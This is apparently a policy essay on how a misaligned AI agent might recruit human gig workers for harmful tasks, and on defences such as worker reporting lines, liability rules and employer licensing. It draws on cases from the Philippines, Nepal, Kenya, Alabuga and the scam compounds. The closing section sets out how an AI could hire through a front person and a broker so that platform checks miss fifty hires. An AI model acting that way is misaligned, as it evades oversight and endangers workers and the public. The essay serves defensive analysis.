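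Turkopticon's founders don't say what share of its reviews proved correct, but they cite a 2014 study in which economists found that the reviews accurately reflected how often a client refused to pay. Workers could judge this well because they had seen the refusals for themselves. Turkopticon also attracted baseless accusations and harassment, and its founders admit they never developed a reliable way of dealing with either.

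These reviews measured how clients treated workers, which makes them poorly suited to catching a rogue AI. An AI agent that paid promptly and answered questions politely would earn excellent ratings, whatever it did with the photographs. The 2014 study found that clients with good reputations attracted workers at nearly twice the rate of clients with bad ones. So a rating site could help a rogue AI recruit, unless workers also rated whether the task made sense.

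Deciding who should run the reporting line is difficult. Silberman and Irani found trade-offs between independent rating systems and ones built into a platform. A platform can check reports against the employer's account history, but it also earns money from that employer. A workers' organisation might get more candid reports but be unable to check them. Turkopticon grew into such an organisation after 2019, and Irani's *Turkopticon* describes how Sherry Stanley, a Mechanical Turk worker, became the first worker to serve as its lead organiser. One workable arrangement would let workers report to an organisation like this and require the platform to answer its questions about the employer.

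### Is the worker guilty of anything?

Workers also have to believe that they can report safely, which depends partly on their own legal liability. Krook's paper starts from an English legal doctrine called innocent agency. If a planner uses someone who doesn't know the facts that make an act criminal, the law treats the planner, not that person, as the offender. In the old case of *Saunders & Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

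On this reasoning, the person who bought the backpack in Krook's example is an innocent agent. But if an AI planned the attack on its own, the blame falls on the AI, which a court cannot convict. Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of five scenarios, including a misaligned agent, a user who wants a crime, and a user nobody can identify. Of the 20 outcomes, he counts one clear case of liability, ten that depend on somebody's knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability.

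The tally makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine outcomes without liability involve the AI agent, which current law cannot convict in any scenario. In all five scenarios, the worker is liable if she knew about the crime.

In his introduction and conclusion, Krook proposes to go further and hold users and workers strictly liable for "common knowledge risks", which means a court could punish them without proof that they intended harm or were careless. He doesn't define which risks would count or what a worker could do to stay within the law. In the part of the paper about workers, he suggests a milder duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. Under that duty, a worker who accepted a huge money transfer from an AI agent without asking questions would be negligent.

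One objection is that the law already limits ignorance as an excuse. Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the person believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Krook accepts that a worker with a "don't ask questions" approach might be guilty on this basis. A man who agrees to leave a package under a soldier's car at five in the morning, and takes care not to learn what is inside, may therefore already have no defence.

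Strict liability would mainly extend liability to workers who suspected nothing, or who felt uneasy and did nothing about it. It probably couldn't deter the first group, since they had nothing to notice. The best argument for it is that workers who risked prosecution whenever a client turned out to be dangerous might refuse to work for clients the platform had not identified, which would force platforms to start checking. But many workers can't afford to refuse, and a display name gives them very little to check. It would be simpler to require platforms to identify their clients.

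### Would liability produce more reports?

The effect of the threat of punishment on reporting probably depends on when the worker becomes suspicious. Before she accepts a job, the threat gives her a reason to turn it down, and reporting the offer takes only a few minutes. After she has done the job, reporting it could amount to a confession. Suppose a woman photographs the back entrance of a warehouse for $25 and reads a week later that someone has burgled it. Under the innocent agent doctrine, she can tell the police what she did and expect them to treat her as a witness. Under strict liability, she might be admitting to an offence, and a sensible lawyer would advise her to say nothing.

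In one of Krook's scenarios, nobody can identify the user behind an agent, so the worker may be the only person the police can find. He thinks they would have a strong incentive to hold her responsible. He also points out that she may have useful evidence, such as a message in which the agent says it has departed from its user's instructions. Krook doesn't discuss reporting, but the police would be much less likely to see that message if she expected them to charge her.

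Ukraine has both harsh penalties and a busy reporting line. The SBU warns that anyone who agrees to work for a foreign intelligence service risks 15 years or life in prison, and it still received 18,000 reports. But the chatbot collects reports of attempted recruitment, so many of its users had presumably not accepted the job. Ukrainian treason law exempts citizens who voluntarily report a criminal assignment from a foreign state, provided they have done nothing to carry it out. A recruit who has completed one small task is not exempt, although he probably knows more about the handler than someone who ignored the first message.

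A dishonest employer can also use a worker's fear of prosecution against her. In *SSU warns* (2026), the Security Service of Ukraine describes handlers who demand that their victims pay to "evade" imprisonment. An AI agent could likewise tell a worker that her last errand was a crime and that she must now do another. Today the claim that she committed a crime would often be false, but strict liability could make it true.

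A better rule would protect workers who report promptly, even if they have already finished the task. Anyone who knew about the crime, or deliberately avoided knowing, would remain liable. Some guilty workers would try to exploit the rule by reporting only after something went wrong, so the protection should probably end once the police have contacted the worker.

### Sorting a thousand reports

Suppose a rogue AI made 100 of 1,000,000 remote hires, and workers reported 5% of the rogue AI's hires and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how many people a rogue AI would hire or how often they would complain. In this example, workers would file 5 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so about one report in 201 would be true.

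The workers in this example are good judges, since they are 50 times as likely to report a hire by the rogue AI as an ordinary one. Before any report, a given hire has a one in 10,000 chance of being the rogue AI's, and a report raises that to about one in 200. The chance stays low because almost all hires are ordinary.

One person could read all the reports in about two months, at 20 minutes each. Deciding what to do about them is harder, because if the platform suspended a client after every report, it would act on 200 false reports for each true one.

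Real lines may do better than this. The FSB's tip line received almost 147,000 calls in 2025, and the agency considered almost 16,000 of them (about 11%) significant for an investigation, according to FSB figures in The Moscow Times' *Russia’s FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026). But callers could report anything, and the FSB itself decided which calls were significant. Charter 97's *Russians Handed Over 150 Thousand Denunciations Against Each Other To The FSB* (2026) reports that only 455 of 68,785 calls to the central line were significant (0.7%), compared with 15,233 of 77,772 calls to regional offices (nearly 20%). Local callers may have more specific things to report, or regional offices may apply the label more generously. Either way, the share labelled significant can differ by a factor of 30 within one agency, so the one in 201 is only an illustration.

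Better questions could raise that share considerably. The line could ask whether the client told the worker to hide the task and whether the client explained what it was for. It should also ask for the client's account name, phone number or wallet address, as the Ukrainian chatbot does with recruiters' numbers and nicknames. Staff could then compare reports with what automated screening of postings has flagged, and group reports about the same client so that somebody is more likely to notice a whole operation. If these questions kept four in five true reports and removed 95% of the false ones, the line would have 4 true reports among 54.

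Rewards are riskier, because they encourage everyone to report. The table shows how the result changes under some equally invented assumptions.

| Design | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions or reward | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Better questions | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Reward for every report (workers report 20% of rogue hires and 1% of ordinary ones) | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
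| Reward only if confirmed (20% and 0.2%) | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Reward only if confirmed, plus better questions | 16 | 100 | 14% |

Paying for every report finds four times as many of the rogue AI's hires, but they are mixed in with 10,000 false reports. Paying only for confirmed reports should deter people who are guessing, but an honest worker may wait months for the money. A worker who turns down a $25 job because it seems wrong loses $25 that day. A platform could cover that loss immediately for a plausible report and pay a larger reward later. It would have to limit how often one person could claim, because two friends could otherwise take turns posting strange jobs and reporting them.

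None of these designs helps when a job is divided so well that no worker suspects anything. If the share of rogue hires that workers report falls from 5% to 0.1%, the rate for ordinary hires, a report is no evidence that the client is rogue. Asking workers about the task wouldn't help much, since their answers would sound like any other worker's.

When reports are informative, the platform should respond in a way an honest client can tolerate. If 4 in 54 reports are true, it could hold the client's next postings, repeat the identity check, and have someone ask what the photographs are for. A market research firm could answer that in one phone call. A front person could pass the identity check again but might not have been told the photographs' purpose.

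## What the licensing of foreign employers and recruiters has achieved

The Philippines, India and Nepal send large numbers of workers abroad, and a worker in Manila or Kathmandu can't visit a hotel in the Gulf before signing a contract. All three states therefore require many foreign employers to prove, before they hire, that they exist and that their jobs are real. These schemes are the closest real-world test of a know-your-employer check, since gig platforms mostly verify workers rather than clients. They have given many workers someone to sue, but have done much less against employers with something to hide, who have generally recruited through people and routes that the checks don't cover.

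### The Philippine system step by step

The Philippine state has overseen work abroad since its Labor Code of 1974. *The Ecosystem of Labor Migration in the Philippines* (Asis and Go, 2024) reports that the number of workers leaving rose from under 36,000 in 1975 to 2.3 million in 2023. Workers normally go through a licensed private agency. The law bans employers from hiring directly, with some exemptions, and the government places a few workers itself.

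A hotel in Morocco that wants to hire 20 Filipino cooks first needs accreditation, which Philippine government rules in the Supreme Court E-Library define as authority to recruit Filipino workers through a licensed agency. According to *Labor & Employment Facilitation Services*, a page from MWO Rabat, the Philippine labour office in Morocco, a foreign employer must pass checks by that office and by the Department of Migrant Workers. A Moroccan family that wants a housekeeper can't apply itself and must go through a licensed placement agency, which puts a company between the worker and the household.

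The hotel also submits a job order listing the positions it wants to fill. The labour office verifies the order, and because its staff work in the same country as the employer, they can phone or visit the hotel. Rules from 2023 cut the time for accreditation and verification abroad from 15 days to between seven and ten, according to the Philippine News Agency. Agencies that have won a presidential award process their own job orders without waiting in the queue.

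The offences listed in SunStar's *DMW bares 20 'mortal sins' for recruiters* suggest how agencies cheat at this step. An agency may file a job order for work that doesn't exist, or name a different employer from the one the worker ends up with. It may also process workers on another agency's job order, much like borrowing a verified account on a gig platform.

The licensed agency in the Philippines then recruits the cooks. It must keep 1.5 million pesos (roughly $26,000) in escrow to cover workers' claims, up from 1 million before 2023. More importantly, the law makes the agency jointly and severally liable with the hotel, so a cook can claim the full amount from either. Under the statute, as reproduced by CHR Observatories, the government can't approve a contract that lacks a clause stating this liability. If the agency is a company, its directors and officers are also personally liable,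 so they can't escape a claim just by closing the company.

The Supreme Court of the Philippines has enforced the clause even where nobody could sue the employer. ATCI, a recruitment agency, had placed a worker with a foreign government ministry. ATCI argued that the ministry was immune from lawsuits, and that the agency owed nothing until a court established the ministry's liability. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that the law exists to give workers immediate recourse.

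Joint liability makes the agency care whom it recruits for, because it must pay if the employer doesn't. The agency might try to recover that cost from workers, so the state also limits fees. According to the Institute for Labor Studies' *Technical consultation on recruitment costs*, an agency may charge a worker at most one month's basic salary, and may not charge domestic workers anything.

### How many Filipinos go through it

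*Analyzing the Characteristics of International Migration in the Philippines* (Tabuga, Vargas and Baino, 2021) reports, from a 2018 national survey, that private agencies had recruited 59% of migrants and foreign employers had hired 34.2% directly. Some of those direct hires were legal, because the government can authorise exceptions, but a third is a large share for a route that the law generally forbids.

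The same survey found that 12.6% of migrants had left without a written contract. This was more common among people whose employer hired them directly and among those who travelled on tourist visas. Workers without a contract miss the main benefit of the system, the joint liability clause, because it is part of the contract.

Unlicensed recruiters remain common. The department handled 299 illegal recruitment cases in the first half of 2025, compared with 71 in all of 2024, according to the Daily Tribune's *Dramatic rise in illegal recruitment, online scams seen* (2025). It closed 32 firms between January and November 2025. The previous annual record was 15, according to SunStar's *DMW shuts down 32 firms for illegal recruitment in 2025*. The department had closed another 12 by May 2026, most recently a visa consultancy.

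It is hard to tell from these figures whether illegal recruitment is growing or the department is getting better at finding it. Convictions are rare. GMA Network reported about 15 in 2024, and Newsline's *Faster services, tougher talk — but are OFWs safer?* counts six in 2025. The authorities also took down some 71,000 illegal recruitment sites online in 2024. Removing a page takes the state little effort, but a recruiter can replace it in minutes.

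None of these numbers compares workers who used the system with similar workers who bypassed it, so they can't show how much abuse the checks prevent. They do show that many people remain outside the system after 50 years of licensing, even with offices abroad and a strong liability rule. The state once tried to solve this by phasing out private recruiters. TWC2's *Recruitment Costs* (2016) says the attempt failed because the recruitment industry was too strong and demand for workers abroad kept growing.

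### India's and Nepal's lighter checks

India runs its checks through eMigrate, an online portal where foreign employers register and then hire through registered recruiting agents. Its main weakness is its narrow scope. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Emigrate Portal* (2024) says the process covers holders of "Emigration Check Required" passports going to 18 listed countries. India mostly issues these passports to people who haven't finished ten years of school. The list includes the Gulf states, Thailand and Malaysia, but not Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos or Russia.

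That made sense for a law from 1983, which ThePrint's *MEA working on new law to replace Emigration Act of 1983* describes as focused on unskilled labour in the Gulf, but less so for a graduate answering an advertisement for an office job in Bangkok. In April 2025 the ministry directed that all overseas recruitment must go through registered agents, whatever the passport or destination, according to a press release from the industry body FIMCA (2025). The directive widens the rule for agents but doesn't by itself mean that anyone checks every employer.

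Nepal checks the demand letter, in which an employer asks a Nepali agency for a certain number of workers. A Russian company, for example, has to submit the letter to the *Demand Attestation* service at Nepal's embassy in Russia, along with an employment contract, a power of attorney for the agency, and a guarantee that it won't send the workers on to a third country. The embassy then attests the papers. Nepal's 2007 law also let a chamber of commerce or a notary attest them, but The Himalayan Times reported that a parliamentary committee wanted to allow this only in countries without a Nepali mission.

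An attestation is reliable only if someone has properly checked the documents. In Malaysia, Nepali workers arrived with contracts and found no jobs. According to Malaysiakini's *Migrant quota fraud*, the contracts were fake, but the embassy attested the papers because three Malaysian ministries had already cleared the applications and it trusted their vetting. In an older case, an agency submitted a demand letter for 292 jobs in Canada that carried the ambassador's forged signature. The Canadian papers may have looked as convincing as the Malaysian ones, but Republica reports that officials in Kathmandu exposed the forgery by asking the ambassador.

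Moving the process online has changed the form of the fraud without ending it. Nepal's embassy in Malaysia now asks employers to register with an email address on the company's own domain, which is a weak test, since anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars. The embassy's *Public Notice on Irregular and Unauthorised Activities Related to Demand Letter Attestation* warns of forged documents, manipulated screenshots and unauthorised access to employers' accounts. Someone who breaks into a real employer's account doesn't have to pass the checks, because the employer already has.

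Some Nepali agencies also charge workers illegal fees and hide the charges by filming the workers before they leave. In CESLAM's *Manpower companies exploiting youths in the guise of free visa*, agency staff ask a worker on camera whether the agency has taken a single rupee from him, and he has to say it hasn't. If he later complains, the state has a video of him contradicting his complaint. The Nepali embassy in Riyadh has also been accused of taking money from employers for verifying documents, which it denies, according to Khabarhub's *Nepali Embassy in Saudi denounces media report* (2024).

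Many people who lose money to recruitment fraud never deal with a licensed agency. A Nepali official told Khadka (*Rising fraud in foreign employment through individual agents*, 2026) that individual agents cheat more people than the agencies do. These agents take cash and use false identities, so victims often have no evidence.

### Gangmaster licensing in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom, as a destination country, licenses gangmasters, who supply workers to farms, food factories and shellfish beds. In 2004, after at least 21 Chinese cockle pickers drowned in Morecambe Bay, Parliament required gangmasters to hold a licence and set up what became the Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority (GLAA). Its inspectors can visit a packhouse, compare payslips with what workers say, and revoke a licence.

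A farm that uses an unlicensed gangmaster also commits an offence, so it has good reason to check that the gangmaster is licensed. GLAA's *Corporate Publications* page refers firms that use gangmasters to a public register and to "Active Check", a service that notifies them if a supplier's licence changes.

In its business plan for 2025–26, the GLAA says it cleared its licensing backlog, cut the time to issue a new licence by 81% and began 121% more compliance inspections. These figures don't show what happened to workers. Centre for London's *Fair Work Agency Briefing* (2025) reports that employers paid an estimated 370,000 people less than the minimum wage in 2024, and that the Home Office received referrals for 19,125 potential victims of modern slavery. Those totals cover the whole economy, and gangmaster licensing covers a small part of it, so they are little evidence of whether licensing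 works.

Revoking a licence can also hurt the workers that licensing is meant to protect. At a roundtable for the UK government's *United Kingdom Labour Market Enforcement Strategy 2025 to 26*, participants complained that seasonal farm workers lack protection when the company behind their visa scheme loses its licence. A gig platform that bans a client in the middle of a job would face the same problem on a smaller scale, and would still need to pay the workers.

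In April 2026 a new Fair Work Agency took over the GLAA's work, together with the teams that enforced the minimum wage and the rules for employment agencies. It has an advantage over the authorities in Manila and Kathmandu because the employer and the workplace are in its own country.

### Job offers that led to scam compounds

Workers from many of the countries that run these checks are held in compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force them to defraud strangers online. The UN human rights office's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries. The Philippines brought home 346 of its citizens from Myanmar in a single group in November 2025, according to The Star's *Philippines brings home 346 workers trafficked to Myanmar scam hubs* (2025).

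The recruiters were often people the survivors knew. OHCHR surveyed 19 survivors and found that seven had accepted an offer from someone they knew and trusted, while another seven had first heard of the job through such a person. In a separate study of 62 survivors, 79% had found the job through acquaintances. Some of these contacts did not know what the job was, but others did, including people inside the compounds who could earn up to $2,000 for each recruit or be released if they found two replacements.

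Many countries license recruitment agencies, and a foreign worker normally needs a work visa. But a friend who forwards a Facebook post has no licence to revoke, and recruiters told people to travel on tourist visas because these were "cheaper and quicker". Some officials helped the recruiters at the border, where a check might still have worked. Airport staff in one man's own country ushered him through despite an emigration restriction in his passport. Licensed agencies were sometimes complicit too.

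Several victims had tried to check the employer themselves. A Thai woman asked a friend with a regular job in Cambodia, who confirmed that she had been recruited the same way. An Indian man's friend showed him the "office" on a video call. Those who applied to strangers went through interviews and typing tests, and dealt with a human resources department. An AI agent could stage all of this for very little money.

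India's eMigrate system can miss the people it needs to cover. Indians with a graduate degree would normally fall outside its passport rule, and 11 of the 19 survivors in the OHCHR survey had one, although the sample is tiny and they came from ten countries. The government told a parliamentary panel that it doesn't know how many Indians are in the compounds, because they often go through fraudulent agents and illegal channels, according to Deccan Herald's *Parliamentary panel takes note of deportations of illegal Indian immigrants from US*. The panel wanted officials to be available by phone or email to help people verify an employer. That would help people who have doubts, but 15 of the 19 survivors had never heard of scam compounds.

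### The drone factory at Alabuga

The Alabuga Start programme brings young foreign women to an industrial zone in Tatarstan, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, where many of them have ended up assembling attack drones. The programme is a harder case for employer verification than the compounds, because the employer never hid its name.

ABC News' *Africans recruited to work in Russia say they were duped* reports 182 recruits in the first half of 2024, mostly from Central and East Africa. The programme advertised on social media with cheerful videos and held events in Uganda, and Russian officials visited more than 26 embassies in Moscow to promote it. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Drone War Built on Lies*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting, says recruiters in South Africa worked through organisations linked to the BRICS group of states. Some recruiters were deceived too. David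 Albright, an analyst who helped expose the scheme, says in ADF's *Africans Trapped Working in Russian Drone Factories* (2025) that early investigations found recruiters in Africa who, when asked, were unaware of what the women's work involved.

Euronews reports that Sierra Leone's ambassador visited the site in May 2024, met five women from his country, and said afterwards that it would be great to have 30 students there. He seems to have thought it was a study programme, as the early advertising claimed. An ambassador on a tour sees what the host chooses to show, and the women may not have felt free to correct him. The Namibian's *Russian firm recruits young African women, also from SA, to build drones* reports that some had signed non-disclosure agreements and complained of heavy surveillance.

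Alabuga would have passed most of the checks in this section. It is a real organisation with premises and jobs, and the state that would vouch for it also supports it. A registration number, a company email address and even a site visit can show who the employer is and whether work exists, but not what the work is for. A job offer from Russia was also not suspicious in itself, since more than 111,000 African workers arrived there in 2024, according to official Russian figures in DW.

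### The front in Ukraine

Kenya requires recruitment agencies to register with its National Employment Authority, and the state authenticates the job orders they issue. These checks should have applied to men who took jobs in Russia. The Star's *Recruitment of Kenyans to Russia persists despite closure of 600 agencies* (2025) reports that the government had struck off more than 600 agencies that didn't meet the requirements.

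In February 2026 a Kenyan intelligence report nevertheless said that 1,000 Kenyans had been recruited to fight for Russia. Nation's *Intelligence report reveals how many Kenyans are fighting in Russia-Ukraine war* says recruiters looked for former soldiers and police officers as well as desperate civilians, and promised them 350,000 shillings (about $2,700) a month. Many recruits thought they were taking ordinary jobs. FPRI's *False Promises* (2026) says that African men who answered such advertisements were pressured to sign contracts in Russian without a translator, and reached the front after as little as a week and a half of training.

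The two agencies that the intelligence report names were not registered with the employment authority, so striking off 600 others did not affect them. Their recruits flew out on tourist visas, and no official had a job order to examine. The report also alleges that recruiters colluded with airport staff, immigration officers, detectives, officers of the employment authority, and staff at the Russian embassy in Nairobi and the Kenyan embassy in Moscow. Michigan Public's *1,000 Kenyans were recruited to fight for Russia in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Russian embassy denied the allegations. The owner of one of the agencies, whom prosecutors have charged over 22 recruits, also denies all charges.

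Enforcement had some effect. Officers at Nairobi's airport intercepted enough travellers that recruiters began to send people through Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa. In September 2025 police raided an apartment building outside the capital and found 22 people waiting to leave, along with 16 passports and 39 unsigned contracts. But border checks could not stop Kenyans who already worked in Qatar or Saudi Arabia and travelled to Russia from there.

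### What changes when the employer is an AI

Joint liability is the part of these systems most worth copying. A worker can't sue an AI agent with no principal, just as the worker in the ATCI case couldn't sue the foreign ministry. A law on the Philippine model would let an unpaid worker claim from the platform without first identifying the client, which would give the platform a financial reason to identify the client in advance. The idea can work outside the Philippines. OHCHR describes a man who, after his release from a compound in Myanmar, won a case in a Kenyan labour court against the agency that had promised him a customer service job in Thailand.

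He could do so because the agency was within the court's reach. Joint liability works only if there is a local party with assets, and a small hiring site may have neither an office in the worker's country nor much money. An escrow deposit would help because the money is already set aside when a worker makes a claim. However, it would also keep some honest start-ups out of the market, while being a minor expense for a large platform.

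A more serious limit is that the Philippine rule depends on workers having something to claim, and a misaligned AI could pay everybody on time. In the example of the burgled warehouse, the photographer would have her $25 and only the owner would have lost anything. To deter such an employer, the law would have to make platforms liable to third parties. Platforms could fairly object that they can't predict what a client will do with a photograph. One compromise would be to hold a platform liable only if it can't identify the client, so that it could avoid liability by verifying the client's identity.

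Accrediting employers suits gig work better than verifying each job order. The Embassy of Nepal in South Africa's *Procedures on Demand Letter Attestation* lists a fee of 1,200 rand (roughly $70) and a wait of up to three working days. Those terms are reasonable for a two-year job, but not for a $25 errand that the client wants done the same afternoon. A platform could accredit a client once and spread the cost over hundreds of tasks. Like the ambassador at Alabuga, however, it would know the client but might still misunderstand the work.

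Platforms can draw a similar lesson from the forged Canadian letter. A platform that doubts a client should call the company the client claims to represent, using a phone number the platform has found itself, because an AI agent could answer the number on the application.

Inspection is much harder to transfer. A GLAA officer can visit a packhouse and talk to the workers, but someone hired to photograph a doorway spends ten minutes on a public street, and someone hired to open accounts works at home. The nearest equivalent to a workplace is the platform's database. Inspectors with a right to search it could read every instruction a client had given, but they could not do this for jobs that an agent arranges over a messaging app.

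The compounds, the drone factory and the Russian army all had to move people across borders, which meant passports, visas, flights and somewhere to keep recruits until they left. Each of these gave the authorities a chance to intervene, even if they often missed it or took bribes to ignore it. A remote task requires none of these, so anyone can stop it only when the client opens an account, posts the task or pays, and private companies control all three steps.

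Workers recruited by an AI system would also be less likely to expose it afterwards, because someone hired to take one photograph may never learn what it was for. Women at Alabuga discovered that they were making drones, and men who thought they had civilian jobs in Russia discovered that they were in an army. The public knows about both schemes largely because some of these workers told journalists and investigators.

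## How people find work and get paid in collapsed economies

The licensing schemes in the Philippines, India and Nepal rely on a state that can register agencies and hear complaints. In Afghanistan, Sudan and Somalia, war and state failure have left people to find work and collect wages largely without such a state. People mostly use cash and hawala in Afghanistan, a banking app in Sudan, and mobile phone payments in Somalia. The Sudanese app works much better on one side of the front line than the other. A remote employer could reach workers in any of these countries by hiring one local broker. The defenses described so far might identify the broker, but not the people the broker hired.

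### Afghanistan

Few Afghans have a salary. *Poverty, basic subsistence and employment*, a briefing from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a UN survey in which salaried jobs provided 11% of household income in 2024 and casual labour provided 40%. It also cites an estimate from the International Labour Organization (ILO) that 13.3% of the labour force was unemployed that year. The ILO counts people as employed if they did even an hour of paid work in the week, which helps explain why the rate seems low for a collapsed economy. A man who carries bricks one day a week, for example, is counted as employed.

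Women have lost most of their access to paid work. In the UN survey, 84% of men had a job, compared with 7% of women. Farge (2026) reports newer ILO data, in which women's labour force participation fell from 16.5% in 2020 to 5.1% in 2026. A remote employer that needed only someone with a phone could offer a woman one of the few jobs open to her. But she might have to collect her pay through a male relative, and then his name would be on record instead of hers.

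The usual business statistics miss most informal work by design. Enterprise Surveys' *Afghanistan 2025* (2026) draws on interviews with managers at 426 firms between July 2025 and January 2026, but it excludes farms, informal firms and businesses with fewer than five employees. CEIC's *Afghanistan Employment and Unemployment* reproduces a modelled ILO estimate that about 22% of workers help in a family business. That figure excludes day labourers and most self-employed people, so the informal share must be much higher.

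Casual jobs typically pass by word of mouth. A foreman who needs ten men for a building site asks his relatives, or picks from the men waiting at a crossroads in the morning. He pays the men in cash that evening, without a written contract, and they may never learn who owns the building. Workers already get jobs through a broker, the foreman, so they would not find it strange if a cousin offered them a day's work for somebody he didn't name.

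Wages from abroad often arrive through hawala. An employer in Dubai gives the money to a dealer there, who tells a partner in Kabul the amount and a code. The worker gives the partner the code and collects the cash. The Dubai dealer now owes the Kabul dealer money, and they may settle weeks later with a shipment of goods or with transfers in the other direction. Dealers keep ledgers, but an entry may contain little more than a code, a name and a sum, and no bank has a copy.

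Most Afghan workers could not be paid through a bank. About one Afghan adult in ten had an account in 2021, according to the World Bank, compared with 79% of adults worldwide in its 2025 report. Most men have the national identity document, the tazkira, but surveys from before the Taliban's return found that women were much less likely to have one. Workers with smartphones could receive stablecoins, but the Taliban banned crypto trading in 2022 and arrested dealers, so converting them to cash is risky.

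### Sudan

The war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, began in April 2023 and split the country's financial system. *Political economy of cash and markets in Sudan* (Egemi and McLean, 2026) is the most detailed account of how money moves there, based on interviews with 338 people between February and April 2025. Egemi and McLean warn that insecurity and mistrust made information hard to collect, which is also a good reason to doubt any precise national figure for informal work in Sudan.

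This research on Sudan covers trade more than hiring, but its findings suggest who would relay a job offer. In Nyala, a city in Darfur, many of the major employers have closed. Young men from groups allied with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have taken over markets in several western towns, sometimes by driving out the previous traders, and their connections protect them from looting. In areas held by the army, people from western Sudan face exclusion as "strange faces". An offer from abroad would probably come through a relative, a trader or somebody close to a commander, because a stranger who advertised openly would have no one to protect the workers or the money.

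People in Sudan move money digitally mainly through Bankak, an app from the Bank of Khartoum. It works best in cities held by the army, where people use it to receive salaries and help from relatives. In the parts of Darfur and Kordofan held by the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the banks have closed and the army has shut down the phone and internet networks. People there reach their accounts through Starlink satellite terminals, and armed groups control and profit from access to them.

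A worker in Nyala who is sent the equivalent of $25 by an employer has to find a terminal, pay for the connection, and find somebody who will exchange her balance for banknotes. In early 2025 that person would have kept 7–10%, leaving her $22.50–$23.25. The fee was about 15% in 2024, and CGAP's *Sudan Dispatch* reported informal withdrawal fees of 10–50% earlier in the war. Paying for her shopping through the app instead would typically cost her 6–8% more than using cash.

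Someone without an account can still receive the money. Egemi and McLean describe people who lack an identity document or a smartphone and rely on a "trusted individual" to accept transfers for them, usually for a fee. The bank accurately records a payment to a customer it has identified, but it doesn't know who ended up with the cash. Banks have made accounts easier to open during the war, and new rules in early 2026 relaxed the identity requirements, but many of the poorest people still rely on someone else's account.

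Telegraph.ng's *With no cash, Sudanese turn to barter, credit* cites a World Bank figure that 15% of Sudanese had bank accounts before the war. The share has probably risen since. CGAP's *Can what remains of Sudan's financial system be used to fight famine* reports growing interest in opening accounts and more than 50 million Bankak transactions since the fighting started. But most of the country's currency circulates outside the banks.

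In the market study, 94.2% of respondents reported that people used hawala. Among informal financial services, local traders and money changers accounted for 48.4% of use, and community and kinship networks for 34.4%. Another 9.4% went through "informal military agencies", so some people already collect their money from an armed group. Dealers elsewhere need the protection of whoever controls the area, although Egemi and McLean found that armed groups don't necessarily control each transaction.

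The RSF's territory has had its own bank, Future Bank, since January 2026. STPT (2026), a group that tracks Sudanese politics and finance, reports that the bank belongs to a company whose country of registration is unknown. Bank officials did not name the company's shareholders, but local sources told STPT that they include prominent businessmen from Darfur. A full client check asks for beneficial owners, so a platform that ran one on this bank might have to turn it away. Investigators also have little reason to expect reliable customer records from it.

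Formal payments are recovering in the parts of Sudan that the army controls. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan central bank restores national electronic payment network* (2026) reports that the central bank reactivated the national payment switch in August, after more than three years of disruption to cash machines and transfers between banks. If the network keeps working, more wages in cities there could leave a record.

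### Somalia

Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and private companies rebuilt much of the payment system without it. Most transactions now go through mobile money in US dollars, on services such as Hormuud's EVC Plus in the south and Telesom's Zaad in the breakaway region of Somaliland. A 2017 survey for the World Bank found that 73% of people over 16 used mobile money, and in 2018 the bank estimated that Somalis made about 155 million such transactions a month, worth $2.7 billion. Even then, Somalis were far more likely than Afghans in 2021 to have a traceable way to receive wages.

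A day labourer doesn't need a bank account or an internet connection to receive mobile money. The employer opens a menu on a basic phone and enters the worker's number and the amount, and the worker gets a text message. The phone company records both numbers, so an ordinary wage in Mogadishu may be easier to trace than one in Kabul or Nyala. But a phone number identifies a worker only if someone checked who bought the SIM card. Somalia had no functioning national identity scheme for about three decades, and a new authority began issuing cards only in 2023.

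Money from abroad usually reaches Somali workers through remittance companies such as Dahabshiil, which grew out of hawala but now hold licences and keep customer records. These companies can pay straight into a mobile money account. Stablecoins would add little for most Somali workers, because their mobile money is already in dollars.

Family and clan matter a great deal in finding work. An employer who doesn't know an applicant will often want a relative or elder to vouch for them, and whoever vouches can expect complaints if the worker steals something. This is a serious check on the worker's identity, but it usually protects the employer rather than the worker. Aid agencies, banks and phone companies use written contracts, while a porter or a builder may have only a verbal promise. In areas controlled by al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that taxes businesses, an employer also needs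 the group's tolerance.

### How one order becomes fifty hires

A broker can turn one recorded job into dozens whose only record is on the broker's phone. There is no documented case of an AI agent hiring people this way, but none of the steps would be unusual.

Suppose an AI agent is working through a front person to get pictures of 50 fuel stations in Sudan. It offers $1,250 on a freelance platform for a survey of fuel prices, and a Sudanese trader in Cairo takes the job. Egemi and McLean report that many wholesalers have moved their operations to Egypt, Chad and other neighbouring countries, so he plausibly has a valid passport, a working bank account and plenty of contacts at home.

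The trader sends voice messages to his cousins and a few WhatsApp groups, asking for one photograph of the nearest fuel station and a note of the price. Fifty people reply. He sends $1,000 to Sudan through a hawala dealer, and relatives there pay each photographer $20. He uploads the 50 pictures, the platform releases the $1,250, and he keeps $250, less the dealer's fee.

Every check on the platform may have worked as designed. The platform has identified the front person and the trader, and it has a record of one client, one worker and one reasonable task. If the client had hired the 50 photographers directly, the platform could have compared their instructions and perhaps noticed that all the stations lay along the same supply route. Instead, those instructions are in voice messages that the platform can't search.

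The photographers don't benefit from the client check either, because they never see the platform. As far as they can tell, the trader's cousin is their employer. If a local inspector asked who had hired them, they would truthfully name the cousin, and he could prove his identity. He might not know that the trader had a client.

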